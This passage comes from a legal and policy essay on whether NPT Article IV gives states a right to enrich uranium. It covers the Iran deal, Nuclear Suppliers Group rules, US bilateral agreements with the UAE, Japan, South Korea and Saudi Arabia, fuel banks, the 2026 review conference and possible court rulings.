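The negotiators also tried to prevent anyone from using the deal as evidence of what the NPT means. Under paragraph 27 of resolution 2231, the deal's provisions "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other State", for principles of international law, or for rights and obligations under the NPT. The deal contains nearly identical language.

The clause matters because later agreements and practice can count as evidence of a treaty's meaning. Iran might have argued that the permanent members of the Security Council had accepted enrichment as part of Article IV, and Western governments might have argued that Iran had accepted caps and extra inspections as conditions of the right. The clause weakens both arguments. Even without it, an agreement among seven governments and the European Union would have been weak evidence of what the treaty's roughly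 190 parties believed it meant.

The clause also protected other states. A supplier could not cite the deal to claim that every country must accept a 300 kg limit, nor could a country with no enrichment plant cite it to claim a legal entitlement to 5,060 centrifuges. But a neighbour of Iran could still ask why it should give up a technology that the major powers had allowed Iran to keep, and a legal answer about precedent was unlikely to satisfy it.

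The Council expected the no-precedent clause to outlast the deal. Resolution 2231 included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the earlier sanctions, and under paragraph 24 the clause would remain in effect even if those sanctions returned.

### What the numbers achieved while the deal held

Iran kept to the main limits. According to a 2018 UN report, the IAEA found in February and May of that year that Iran had no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges installed at Natanz and had not enriched uranium above 3.67%. By then the deal had been in operation for more than two years.

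Inspectors could reach those findings by counting machines and measuring uranium, without taking a position on Article IV. Governments could use the results whether or not they thought Iran had a right to enrich. This was a real achievement after seven years in which the Council's order had failed to stop the programme. The wording was only part of the reason, since Iran also wanted relief from sanctions. But given what had happened in Geneva in early November 2013, the six powers would probably not have reached a deal if they had insisted on settling the right first.

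The limits were less secure than the order they replaced. The Council had made suspension mandatory, but in resolution 2231 it only "endorsed" the deal and urged its full implementation, and the deal described Iran's measures as voluntary. Iran stated in the text that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The Council's role was also due to end ten years after the deal's formal adoption, although the caps on enrichment level and stockpile ran for 15. During the remaining years, a government that suspected cheating could not have used snapback and would have needed a new resolution, which a permanent member could veto.

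The unresolved question was clearest in the expiry dates. After 15 years Iran could build a much larger enrichment industry, but the parties had not agreed whether it would then be exercising a right or giving others a new reason for restrictions. The preface required the later programme to be consistent with "international non-proliferation norms", which the parties did not define.

The United States withdrew in May 2018, before any of these limits had expired. Agreement on the right would probably not have prevented that, because a new American president rejected the deal as a whole, but it might have narrowed the argument that followed. Without it, Iran could say that it had accepted limits only voluntarily and was free to expand, and Washington could demand an end to enrichment without contradicting anything it had conceded in the text. The deal set ceilings for a fixed period but no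 minimum that Iran could keep if the deal failed.

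## Export rules, bilateral promises and fuel banks

Most governments face the question of enrichment when they try to buy a reactor, a centrifuge plant or a fuel contract. The seller sets conditions, and the buyer accepts them or looks for another supplier. Governments were controlling enrichment this way long before the 2015 Iran deal, and they have never had to agree on what Article IV means to do so.

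### The suppliers' club

In May 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporters concluded that they needed common rules stricter than the treaty's requirement that exports be under safeguards. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 members. They agreed their first guidelines in 1977 and sent them to the IAEA for publication in 1978, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification. Members promised little more than restraint on enrichment and reprocessing exports.

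Members adopt the guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own export licences. The guidelines are not a treaty, so a government does not break international law by ignoring them.

In February 2004 President George W. Bush asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. This rule would have divided countries by whether they had built plants by 2004, regardless of their record under the NPT. The members could not agree, and in June 2011 they adopted criteria for these exports instead.

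Suppliers should now sell this technology only to states that comply with their non-proliferation obligations, a limit that the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011) welcomed. The buyer also needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. "Pending this", "appropriate safeguards agreements" with the IAEA, including a regional arrangement approved by the agency's Board, are enough, according to the text reproduced by EDAM (2012), a Turkish research centre. Meeting these conditions does not entitle a state to a sale, because suppliers may weigh "any relevant factors" at their national discretion.

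The regional exception suits Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's facilities through a joint agency and have not adopted additional protocols. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, traces the exception to an earlier dispute, when Bush also wanted to make the protocol a condition of all nuclear exports and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa objected. JAEA thinks Argentina and Brazil objected because they had not ratified a protocol themselves, while South Africa opposed any limit beyond the safeguards the NPT requires. South Africa and Turkey reportedly still opposed the enrichment criteria in 2010, and the other members seem to have amended the draft to satisfy them.

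*The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich) presents the 2011 agreement as a vivid example of the group's work against proliferation. Hibbs (2011), a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, was less enthusiastic and called it a "patchwork compromise" with states that feared discrimination by the few countries that dominate commercial fuel-making.

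### Can a club narrow a treaty right?

Critics of the NSG object that a few dozen exporters cannot rewrite a treaty with about 190 parties. They are right, but exporters can restrict their own sales without rewriting the treaty. The guidelines on sales do not forbid enrichment, so a state that builds its own centrifuges does not violate them. The exporters rely on their freedom not to sell, which the United States reserved in 1968 when it said that the duty to exchange technology would not override its export laws.

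The objection is stronger against collective refusals. A buyer refused by one seller can try another, unless all the sellers have agreed to refuse it. Article IV obliges those sellers to "facilitate" exchange, which must rule out some conduct. It plausibly rules out a permanent joint refusal to deal with states in good standing, which is roughly what Bush proposed. The 2011 criteria are easier to defend because a buyer can meet most of them by its own conduct, for instance by signing a protocol. The discretion clause weakens that defence, since a buyer cannot know in advance what else will count against it.

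Suppliers reply that controls help trade by giving exporters confidence that nobody will misuse what they sell. Goodman reports this argument and finds little empirical evidence that controls infringe anyone's rights. That finding is convincing for reactors and medical isotopes, but there has been very little trade in enrichment technology to examine. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a research and advocacy group in Washington, the United States has never transferred enrichment technology directly to a state without nuclear weapons.

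The Nuclear Suppliers Group damaged its own case in 2008, when it exempted India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT, from the rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. The exemption allowed India to buy reactors and fuel, though the group's 2011 criteria still barred it from buying enrichment technology. States that had renounced nuclear weapons could fairly ask what they had gained if suppliers would waive a central condition for a country that had not.

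### American agreements with four partners

Before American companies can export reactors or fuel, the buyer's government must sign a "123 agreement", named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act. One of the law's nine conditions for these agreements gives Washington a veto over the enrichment or reprocessing of material that the partner obtains or produces through the agreement. The veto covers only that material, so a partner that enriches its own uranium in its own machines may not need permission.

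In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up that freedom as well, permanently renouncing enrichment and reprocessing whatever the source of the material. American politicians came to call these terms the "gold standard". A South Korean consortium then built four large reactors there.

Japan has far more freedom. Its agreement with the United States, in force since 1988, gives advance consent for reprocessing used fuel, so Japan does not have to ask each time. Japan already had a reprocessing plant and pilot centrifuges when it negotiated these terms, and the United States was largely accepting what existed.

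South Korea has one of the world's larger reactor fleets but no enrichment plant. It may enrich uranium only to levels below 20%, and only with written American consent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026). It wants standing approval instead. Presidents Lee Jae Myung and Donald Trump discussed this in October 2025, and their governments published a joint fact sheet the following month. In it, the United States supported a "process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing, as quoted in The Korea Herald's *FM, US energy secretary reaffirm need for progress on uranium enrichment, reprocessing*.

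The first formal talks took place only in June 2026. Seoul described its aims for enrichment as purely civilian and commercial, and said that its planned nuclear-powered submarines would need a separate agreement, according to The Standard's *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*. On 29 October 2026 a US official told reporters in Seoul that he saw opportunities for co-operation on enrichment and reprocessing, but that "there are a lot of issues" to work through, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. The consent requirement therefore still applied a year after the summit. Seoul does have some bargaining power, because Washington regards Korean companies as all but essential to its plans for new reactors, as Park (2026) reports in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost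 mandatory'*.

### The Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia negotiated for more than a decade and refused to give up enrichment or accept an additional protocol. The Trump administration dropped both demands. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement on 20 July 2026 and his Saudi counterpart signed two days later.

The U.S.-Saudi agreement, which the Arms Control Association examined, provides that material it covers "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing". The two governments must first complete a two-year joint study. Enrichment could then go up to 5%, and to 20% after a second study. The United States will not hand over centrifuge designs, but according to press reports it might build and run a "black box" plant, whose machinery Saudi staff could not examine. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites another report that Saudi Arabia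 could still pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study goes against it. If that is correct, an unfavourable study would only delay the project.

Instead of the additional protocol, the two governments negotiated their own safeguards agreement. At 24 hours' notice, IAEA inspectors could visit the sites where Americans and Saudis co-operate, but they would apparently gain no new right to look for undeclared work elsewhere. The Arms Control Association considers this a departure from the NSG's 2011 criteria. Washington could answer that the criteria accept "appropriate safeguards agreements" in the interim, and that the IAEA's Board must approve this one before any co-operation starts. But the criteria accept such agreements only "pending this", meaning until a protocol is in force, and the Saudi agreement does not require a protocol at any later date. Argentina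 and Brazil, however, have relied on the same words for 15 years without adopting protocols, so the interim can evidently last a long time.

War on the Rocks' *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026) assesses the deal more favourably. The study must consider proliferation risk as well as economics, and it covers conversion, the step that turns uranium into gas for centrifuges. The commentary also argues that the 5% ceiling would keep Saudi Arabia a reasonable distance from weapons material. However, about 70% of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium is already complete at 5%, and the text leaves the other enrichment arrangements to be worked out later.

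The day after he announced the deal, Trump posted that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel, and that there would be "no enrichment of material!" Hindustan Times' *A pact, then a spanner* found the scope of the enrichment remark unclear. Neither condition is in the text his administration sent to Congress on 24 August. In early December *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, predicted that the agreement would enter into force later that month. White House officials still insisted on Saudi Arabia joining the accords, and the Democrats, who had just won both chambers of Congress, could obstruct the deal through legislation and budgets.

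### What is left of "without discrimination"

| Partner | Terms for making fuel | Additional protocol |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Permanent renunciation | In force |
| Japan | Advance consent to reprocess, alongside an existing enrichment industry | In force |
| South Korea | Enrichment below 20% with written US consent, under renegotiation | In force |
| Saudi Arabia | Possible enrichment to 5%, later 20%, after joint studies and written agreement | None, and none required |

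These terms may not violate Article IV in a strict legal sense. The words "without discrimination" are in its first paragraph, which concerns each party's right to develop nuclear energy. The second paragraph, on exchange between states, does not repeat them. A supplier can therefore argue that it may offer different contracts to different customers. It can also argue that the UAE signed its own freely.

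The usual political defence is that suppliers distinguish between states by their conduct. That explains Iran's treatment reasonably well, but not why the UAE, which accepted the wider inspections, has the strictest terms in the table while Saudi Arabia obtained a path to enrichment without accepting them. The Saudi crown prince said in 2018 that his country would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran built a bomb. A US intelligence assessment that September concluded that Riyadh had not ruled out nuclear weapons, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The difference between the two neighbours seems to come from timing and bargaining power. Trump's demand about Israel is unrelated to nuclear conduct.

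South Korea's record is also awkward. In 2004 it told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a very small amount of uranium four years earlier, some of it to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. A milder response was reasonable, because the amounts were tiny compared with those in Iran's undeclared work and South Korea had reported the work itself. But the Board was still using its judgment about a friendly government, which gives Iranian diplomats a real comparison to cite.

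American officials once had a simpler answer to the charge of discrimination. In the Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal*, the former Pentagon official Matthew Kroenig says that Washington's limits on fuel-making had been "imposed on friends and enemies alike", South Korea included. That was never quite true, because Japan was an exception, but the rule was easy to state. Kroenig opposes enrichment in Saudi Arabia partly because it would end that policy.

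Giving one state better terms also tends to make others less willing to accept stricter ones. The UAE can ask to reopen its agreement if a neighbour gets a better one, although it isn't clear whether the possibility of a Saudi plant is enough or whether the plant has to exist. The Arms Control Association expects Iran to be less willing to accept a long moratorium or the additional protocol if Saudi Arabia might have centrifuges on its soil after two years.

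### The states that already enrich

Six non-nuclear-weapon states have enrichment programmes, though Iran's main plants suffered heavy damage in the strikes of June 2025.

| State | Joined the NPT | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1975 | Almelo, from the early 1970s |
| Germany | 1975 | Gronau, from 1985 |
| Japan | 1976 | Pilot plant from 1979, commercial plant at Rokkasho from 1992 |
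| Argentina | 1995 | Pilcaniyeu, announced in 1983, later idle and reopened in 2015 on a small scale |
| Brazil | 1998 | Naval programme from the 1980s, industrial plant at Resende from 2006 |
| Iran | 1970 | Natanz, from 2006 |

South Africa used to belong to this group. It enriched uranium for bombs, dismantled the bombs, joined the NPT in 1991 and closed its last enrichment plant a few years later.

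This record is hard to reconcile with the narrow reading. Germany and Japan openly built commercial plants as parties to the treaty, and the IAEA has inspected the plants for decades. Argentina and Brazil already had the technology when they joined, and nobody made them give it up. A declared enrichment plant in a country that has renounced the bomb would seem to call for a reaction, so the other parties' silence is some evidence that they accepted it. American acceptance of such plants may have been bad policy, as Sokolski and Squassoni maintain, but governments that thought the plants unlawful had half a century to object.

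The list shows that states may enrich, but not that others must help them or leave them alone, so it supports the broad reading less than its defenders usually claim. Brazil and Japan relied largely on their own engineers, the Dutch and Germans pooled their work with Britain, and Iran obtained its first centrifuge designs on the black market. West Germany agreed in 1975 to supply Brazil with a different enrichment technology, the jet nozzle, but its decision to sell does not show that any other government is obliged to.

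The conditional reading fits the cases best, since the Security Council ordered only one state on the list to stop, the one with a non-compliance finding. But there are only six cases, and trust may explain them just as well as law does. In 2004, for example, Brazil screened its centrifuges at Resende from IAEA inspectors to protect commercial secrets. Brazil and the agency negotiated a compromise, and nobody proposed sanctions.

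### Fuel for states that stay out

Bush's 2004 speech also offered reliable access to reasonably priced reactor fuel to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Goodman recounts that some governments suspected an attempt to take away their right to the technology. They had grounds for suspicion, because the United States had its own fuel industry and Bush wanted, in the same speech, to prevent more states from starting enrichment.

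Developing countries also worried about depending on a few sellers, and Iran's experience showed the risk decades before the IAEA found the country in non-compliance. In the 1970s Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, but never received the uranium it believed it was owed. After the 1979 revolution, West German contractors abandoned the Bushehr reactor and the United States cut off fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

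The IAEA tried to meet these objections with its own fuel bank. Its Board approved the plan in December 2010, and Kazakhstan opened the storage building at Oskemen in 2017. Two deliveries in late 2019 filled it with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Donors, including the United States, the European Union, the UAE and a foundation-backed American charity, provided about $150 million. A state can buy from the bank if it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, no unresolved safeguards problem before the Board, and a reactor whose fuel supply has failed and cannot be restored through the market. It pays the market price. Buyers do not have to renounce anything, as they would have under Bush's offer, and the Board said that states would remain free to develop a national fuel cycle.

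No state is publicly known to have drawn on the bank, or on a 120-tonne reserve that Russia has kept at Angarsk since 2010. Both exist for emergencies and the commercial market has mostly worked, so this does not prove that they have failed. There is little sign that they have persuaded any state not to enrich, which is a better test. The UAE made its promise before either existed, and South Korea and Saudi Arabia have both pressed for enrichment since the Kazakh bank opened.

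The bank is also small. Its uranium would run one large reactor for about three years, or the UAE's four reactors for roughly six months. The uranium is stored as gas, not finished fuel, so a country that has quarrelled with the company making its fuel rods would still have to find another company to make them.

Washington's recent behaviour makes its old advice less persuasive. American law will stop imports of Russian reactor fuel after 2028, and the United States has invested about $3 billion in enrichment, partly to secure its own supply. That is a sensible response to depending on an unfriendly seller. South Korea says it also wants enrichment to secure a stable fuel supply, and it is hard to explain why that reason should be valid only for countries that already have the technology.

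A jointly owned plant would give countries more than a right to buy fuel. In 2007 Saudi Arabia suggested one for the Middle East, to be built on neutral territory. In June 2025 the physicist Frank von Hippel and three colleagues, including the former Iranian negotiator Seyed Hossein Mousavian, proposed a Gulf consortium as the basis of a new agreement between Iran and the United States, which were then negotiating. Goodman cites their article as an example of how voluntary fuel arrangements might help resolve a case of non-compliance. Iran could describe its share as exercising its right to peaceful nuclear use, while its neighbours would have their own staff on site and a reason to watch for anything unusual.

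The hard question is where to put the centrifuges. If they are in Iran, the government can expel its partners and keep the machines. If they are elsewhere, Iran would own part of a plant that other governments control, as it did with Eurodif. Shared ownership also does not keep technology secret. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor that worked for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and used them to start Pakistan's programme. His network later sold the designs to Iran.

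The Saudi agreement could also weaken the case for a shared plant. The Arms Control Association points out that states have less reason to pursue regional arrangements when each can negotiate its own terms with Washington. If Saudi Arabia expects an American-built plant at home, it does not need a share in one with Iran.

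## The review conferences, and why no body has ruled

Suppliers and buyers can agree on a reactor sale without agreeing on what Article IV means. The treaty's parties could settle its meaning at their review conferences, which normally take place every five years and by custom adopt a final document by consensus. In 2000 and 2010 the parties approved wording about fuel-cycle policy that is probably the best support for the broad reading outside the treaty. The three conferences since then, most recently in April and May 2026, all ended without agreement on a substantive document.

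### What the parties agreed in 2000 and 2010

In the final document of the 2000 review conference, the parties reaffirmed the inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy and, "in this connection", confirmed that each country's choices in this field "should be respected" without jeopardising "its fuel cycle policies". They used the same wording in 2010 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Materials from Previous Review Conferences*, 2026, part of a briefing book on the NPT).

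The parties adopted only one part of the 2010 document, a list of 64 actions. They took note of the other part, a review of how the treaty was working, which the president of the conference wrote on his own responsibility. Both parts include the wording on fuel-cycle policies, but only the president's review connects it to the inalienable right. In Action 47 of the adopted list, the parties just call on states to respect one another's choices. The 2000 document is better evidence for the broad reading, because the parties adopted that connection there by consensus.

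### Is this a later agreement on the treaty's meaning?

A conference decision can count as a later agreement under the Vienna Convention, and a supporter of the broad reading can make a good case that the 2000 wording does. The parties referred to fuel-cycle policies immediately after the right to peaceful use, and whether to enrich is one of the main choices in any such policy. The United States and its allies joined the consensus. A defender of the narrow reading can answer that buying fuel and storing waste are also fuel-cycle policies, so the parties need not have had enrichment in mind. That is possible but seems strained, because several of the states at the conference were enriching uranium.

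The usual reply, and Goodman's, is that the conferences repeated Article IV without extending it. The wording partly supports this. The parties wrote that choices "should" be respected, which is how diplomats usually phrase a political commitment. They also protected the choices of "each country" about peaceful nuclear energy, which includes a supplier's choice not to sell centrifuges. The same sentence protects "international cooperation agreements", and the UAE renounced enrichment in one of those.

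Iran would also have to accept the rest of the passage. In 2000 the parties said that states exercise the right in conformity with Articles I, II and III, and in 2010 they added Article IV itself to the list. The treaty's own wording on the right mentions only Articles I and II. Article III covers safeguards, so if the review documents are authoritative on the meaning of Article IV, safeguards are a condition of the right, as Perkovich argued and Joyner denied.

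The 2010 conference ended on 28 May. Twelve days later the Security Council adopted resolution 1929 against Iran's enrichment programme, with twelve NPT parties voting in favour. Their votes are further evidence that these governments did not think they had just promised to leave every fuel-cycle policy alone.

The conferences mostly repeated the treaty, but Action 38 of the 2010 conference went further. In it, the parties called on one another to observe the "legitimate right" of all parties to "full access" to nuclear material, equipment and technological information for peaceful purposes. Mexico had tried and failed to get a right to access into the treaty in 1968, and developing countries can fairly say that they obtained those words 42 years later. But in Action 36, the same parties encouraged governments to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" for their export controls.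 That phrase easily fits the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, so suppliers can cite the 2010 text too.

The consensus texts therefore give the most support to the claim that a state may enrich uranium. They are hard to reconcile with the view that non-nuclear-weapon states cannot lawfully make nuclear fuel, and they add to the evidence from the treaty's drafting and from the plants in Germany and Japan. They give much less support to the claims that other states must supply the technology or may not impose sanctions.

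### The conference of 2026

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that diplomats from 130 states attended the conference, which opened in New York on 27 April. On the first day, the United States objected at length to the Non-Aligned Movement's nomination of Iran as a vice-president. The post is largely ceremonial. Under the draft rules in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a simple majority elects 34 vice-presidents, who help the president run the meeting. The objectors could embarrass Iran, but they would have needed many non-aligned votes to exclude it.

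The president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated his first draft of a final document on 6 May, unusually early. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that in 2022 delegates saw no such draft until the last week. Three committees, one of them responsible for Article IV, were supposed to improve the text, but all three ended with procedural reports and no agreed recommendations. Viet then tried going through the text in open session, but after two full sessions the delegates had not finished the preamble. On 19 May he moved the talks into closed session.

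The table shows how the passages on Iran changed. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* quotes the second draft and part of the first. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft with the last.

| Draft | Iran's nuclear programme | Attacks on nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|
| First, 6 May | Extensive passages on findings of non-compliance and on undeclared material | "Grave concerns expressed" about attacks on Iranian facilities, and a call for restraint |
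| Second, 13 May | Concern about unresolved safeguards issues, with support for a diplomatic solution | A general appeal not to attack peaceful facilities, without naming Iran |
| Last two, 21 and 22 May | "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", and no mention of diplomacy | General language only |

Viet was trying to save the document by removing anything a government could not accept. In the last draft he also dropped references to North Korea's weapons, the UN-backed safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia power plant in Ukraine, and the deployment of American nuclear weapons in allied countries. The third draft had called for human control over nuclear weapons "at all times" and for reducing the risks from AI. According to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026), the next draft contained only a general reference to discussing emerging technologies. A passage close to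 an AI red line was therefore removed during private consultations, without any government having to oppose it in a vote.

The text on peaceful uses seems to have been much milder. According to *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unsigned comparison of the first two drafts, the parties would have acknowledged the contribution of nuclear science to development and noted the growing interest in small reactors. They would also have described the additional protocol as a "voluntary, sovereign decision", much as they had in 2010. The comparison is marked as unverified, though its version of the second draft's paragraph on Iran matches the Arms Control Association's.

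Viet issued his last draft at midnight, at the start of 22 May. The sentence about Iran was now in paragraph 15, the only one still in brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. According to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States insisted on keeping the reference to Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the earlier passage on attacks was no longer in the text.

A president can put a text forward anyway and force the objectors to block it in public. Elbahtimy (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the objector would have been either Iran or the United States, depending on whether the sentence stayed in. That evening Viet told the delegates that he would not put the document forward. "No one blocked consensus because I realized there was not consensus," he said afterwards. The US delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final draft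 and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage. The United States then proposed saving the paragraphs on reforming the review process as a separate decision, but this also failed after Russia and China opposed it.

### Paragraph 15 and Article IV

Paragraph 15 was about weapons, so this failure was not simply another round in the dispute over enrichment. Article II already forbids Iran to make or acquire nuclear weapons, under any reading of Article IV. Iran had itself used almost the same words as paragraph 15 in the 2015 deal, where it reaffirmed that under no circumstances would it "ever seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

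Iran could still object to the 2026 wording without claiming any right to a bomb. In 2015 it was making its own pledge as part of a bargain that ended sanctions. In 2026 other governments would have been telling Iran what it could never do, in a paragraph about non-compliance, after the United States and Israel had bombed its facilities. The word "never" also goes further than the treaty, which allows any party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

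The passage on attacks also did not formally concern Article IV, though Iran links the two because it regards military strikes as a violation of its right. In 2010, the parties had already called on all states to respect an IAEA decision prohibiting attacks on nuclear installations, and Viet kept a similar general passage. The dispute was about naming Iran's sites. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) describes the missing language as condemning the attacks, but the first draft only noted the concerns that others had expressed.

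Paragraph 15 was relevant to the argument over the right only because it expressed "serious concern" about unresolved breaches of safeguards agreements and called for a prompt return to compliance. Supporters of the conditional reading could have cited it as evidence that all the parties considered such breaches important. But it did not mention enrichment, and Article IV would have meant much the same even if Iran and the United States had both accepted the draft.

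Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) concludes that a consensus meeting cannot be the main place to judge an active crisis. It gives 1985 as a counterexample, because the parties reached agreement that year although Israel had bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq four years earlier. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, partly credits the 1985 president, Mohamed Shaker, who also wrote the history of the treaty's drafting. One of his methods was "agreeing to disagree". A future president could treat Article IV this way and record both views, which would give the parties a document but not a common interpretation.

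Voting would not give them one either. Under the draft rules, if delegates cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can decide after a 48-hour wait, provided they include a majority of the states taking part. The non-aligned states might come close to that number. But the Vienna Convention requires a later agreement to be between the parties, and a text that the United States and its allies had voted against would mainly be evidence that the parties disagreed.

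The failure in 2026 did not cancel what the parties had agreed earlier. Twelve states, including Germany, Japan, Mexico and the UAE, had already argued in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026) that past commitments "remain valid". The next review conference is in 2031, so the 2010 wording will be at least 21 years old before the parties can replace it.

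### The IAEA Board and the arbitrators

The IAEA's Board of Governors comes closest to ruling on Iran, but it decides only whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement. The president of the 2010 review conference called the IAEA the "competent authority" for verifying compliance with those agreements, but did not extend this to Article IV. A Board finding establishes a fact that matters a great deal on the conditional reading, but the Board has no mandate to decide whether that fact legally suspends the right.

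Iran's safeguards agreement also has an arbitration clause, which has attracted little attention. If Iran and the agency cannot settle a dispute about what the agreement means, either can demand a tribunal. Each side picks one arbitrator, those two choose a third, and the tribunal's decision binds both sides. The clause excludes disputes about a Board finding that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons. Iran might have argued that this exclusion did not cover the 2005 finding, because the Board based that finding on the agency's statute.

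In 2007, Iran stopped applying a rule that required it to report new nuclear plants as soon as it decided to build them. The agency answered that Iran could not drop the rule on its own. The dispute was suited to arbitration because it was narrow and concerned the meaning of an agreement, but neither side asked for a tribunal, and both continued to assert their positions for years.

Arbitration would have helped with Article IV only indirectly, because the tribunal interprets the safeguards agreement. Its decision binds Iran and the agency. The agreement requires the agency to avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development, so Iran could have raised some of its arguments about peaceful use, but it could not have obtained a ruling against the United States or the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

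### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented. Many treaties include a clause giving that consent in advance, but the NPT does not. A state can also accept the Court's jurisdiction in general, but among the five nuclear-weapon states only Britain currently does, with exceptions.

Iran has looked for other routes to the Court. In 2018 it sued the United States under a 1955 friendship treaty over renewed sanctions, and in 2021 the Court decided that it could hear the case. But that treaty is about commerce and exempts measures relating to fissionable materials. After Iran sued, the United States terminated the treaty, so Iran cannot use it for later events. The IAEA's statute sends disputes about itself to the Court, which might let Iran challenge how the Board handled its case. But the judges would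 be interpreting the statute, so anything they said about Article IV would be incidental.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, filed claims about disarmament against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, so only those three cases went ahead. The judges dismissed all three in 2016, holding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed. They split evenly in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. Britain then excluded most claims about nuclear weapons from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

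An advisory opinion avoids the problem of consent because there is no defendant. The UN General Assembly or the Security Council can ask the Court any legal question. The IAEA, with the Assembly's authorisation, can ask legal questions that fall within its activities. In 1996 the Court applied the same limit to the World Health Organization, refusing to say whether using nuclear weapons was lawful because the question lay outside the agency's work.

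The judges answered the General Assembly on the same subject that day, and their opinion is the best guide to what a ruling on Article IV might achieve. The Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the central answer, and the president's vote again decided it. Article VI, which the Assembly had not directly asked about, obliges the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. That seemed to require only an effort, but the judges held unanimously that states must also "bring to a conclusion" such negotiations.

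An advisory opinion has authority but binds nobody. The parties to the NPT merely noted this one in 2000 and again in 2010. In 2026, according to Chatham House, the five nuclear-weapon states forced the removal of language that called on them even to begin negotiations. The opinion did give states without nuclear weapons a strong legal argument, which they have used ever since. Iran or the Non-Aligned Movement could expect about as much from a favourable opinion on Article IV, which they could quote for decades while suppliers could still refuse to sell.

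### Amending the treaty, or asking the Security Council

The parties could also change the text, though they never have. Under Article VIII, any party may propose an amendment, and a third of them can require a conference to consider it. The amendment then needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board when the proposal circulates. That gives more than 30 governments a veto. The same governments must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and even then it binds only the states that have ratified it. If the others agreed to ban enrichment, Iran could decline to ratify and remain under the old Article IV.

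The Security Council, by contrast, can bind almost every state quickly. It ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium without deciding what Article IV means. It is unlikely to decide that now, because Russia would veto a resolution that adopted the narrow reading and the United States would veto one that adopted the broad reading. The Council could ask the Court for an opinion instead, but its divided members would first have to agree on what to ask.

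### Would either side want a ruling?

A request from the General Assembly is the most practical of these routes because it needs only a majority, and the Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 of the UN's 193 members. Many of the same governments used that majority in 1994 to send the question about nuclear weapons to the Court over the objections of the United States, Britain, France and Russia. They have not done so for Article IV, despite more than 20 years of argument over Iran. Some may have had other priorities, and Iran's Gulf neighbours have little wish to help it. An opinion from the Court could also leave the non-aligned states worse off.

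Judges following the Vienna Convention would probably find that the treaty permits safeguarded enrichment for peaceful purposes but does not require any supplier to provide the technology. They might well add, citing the consensus text of 2000, that a state in breach of its safeguards agreement cannot rely on Article IV. Non-aligned governments would gain confirmation of a freedom that most of them do not use, but lose the argument that "fullest possible exchange" entitles them to more. Iran might be worse off than it is now.

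The United States would not welcome such a ruling either. American officials have been able to accept enrichment in Japan, forbid it in the UAE, negotiate over it in South Korea and demand its end in Iran, and they have explained each decision as policy. A judgment that enrichment is lawful would make the demand on Iran harder to defend, even if the United States could still refuse sales. The judges might also be asked whether bombing safeguarded sites is legal. And whichever side lost could threaten to leave the treaty, which would harm both sides more than the present ambiguity does.

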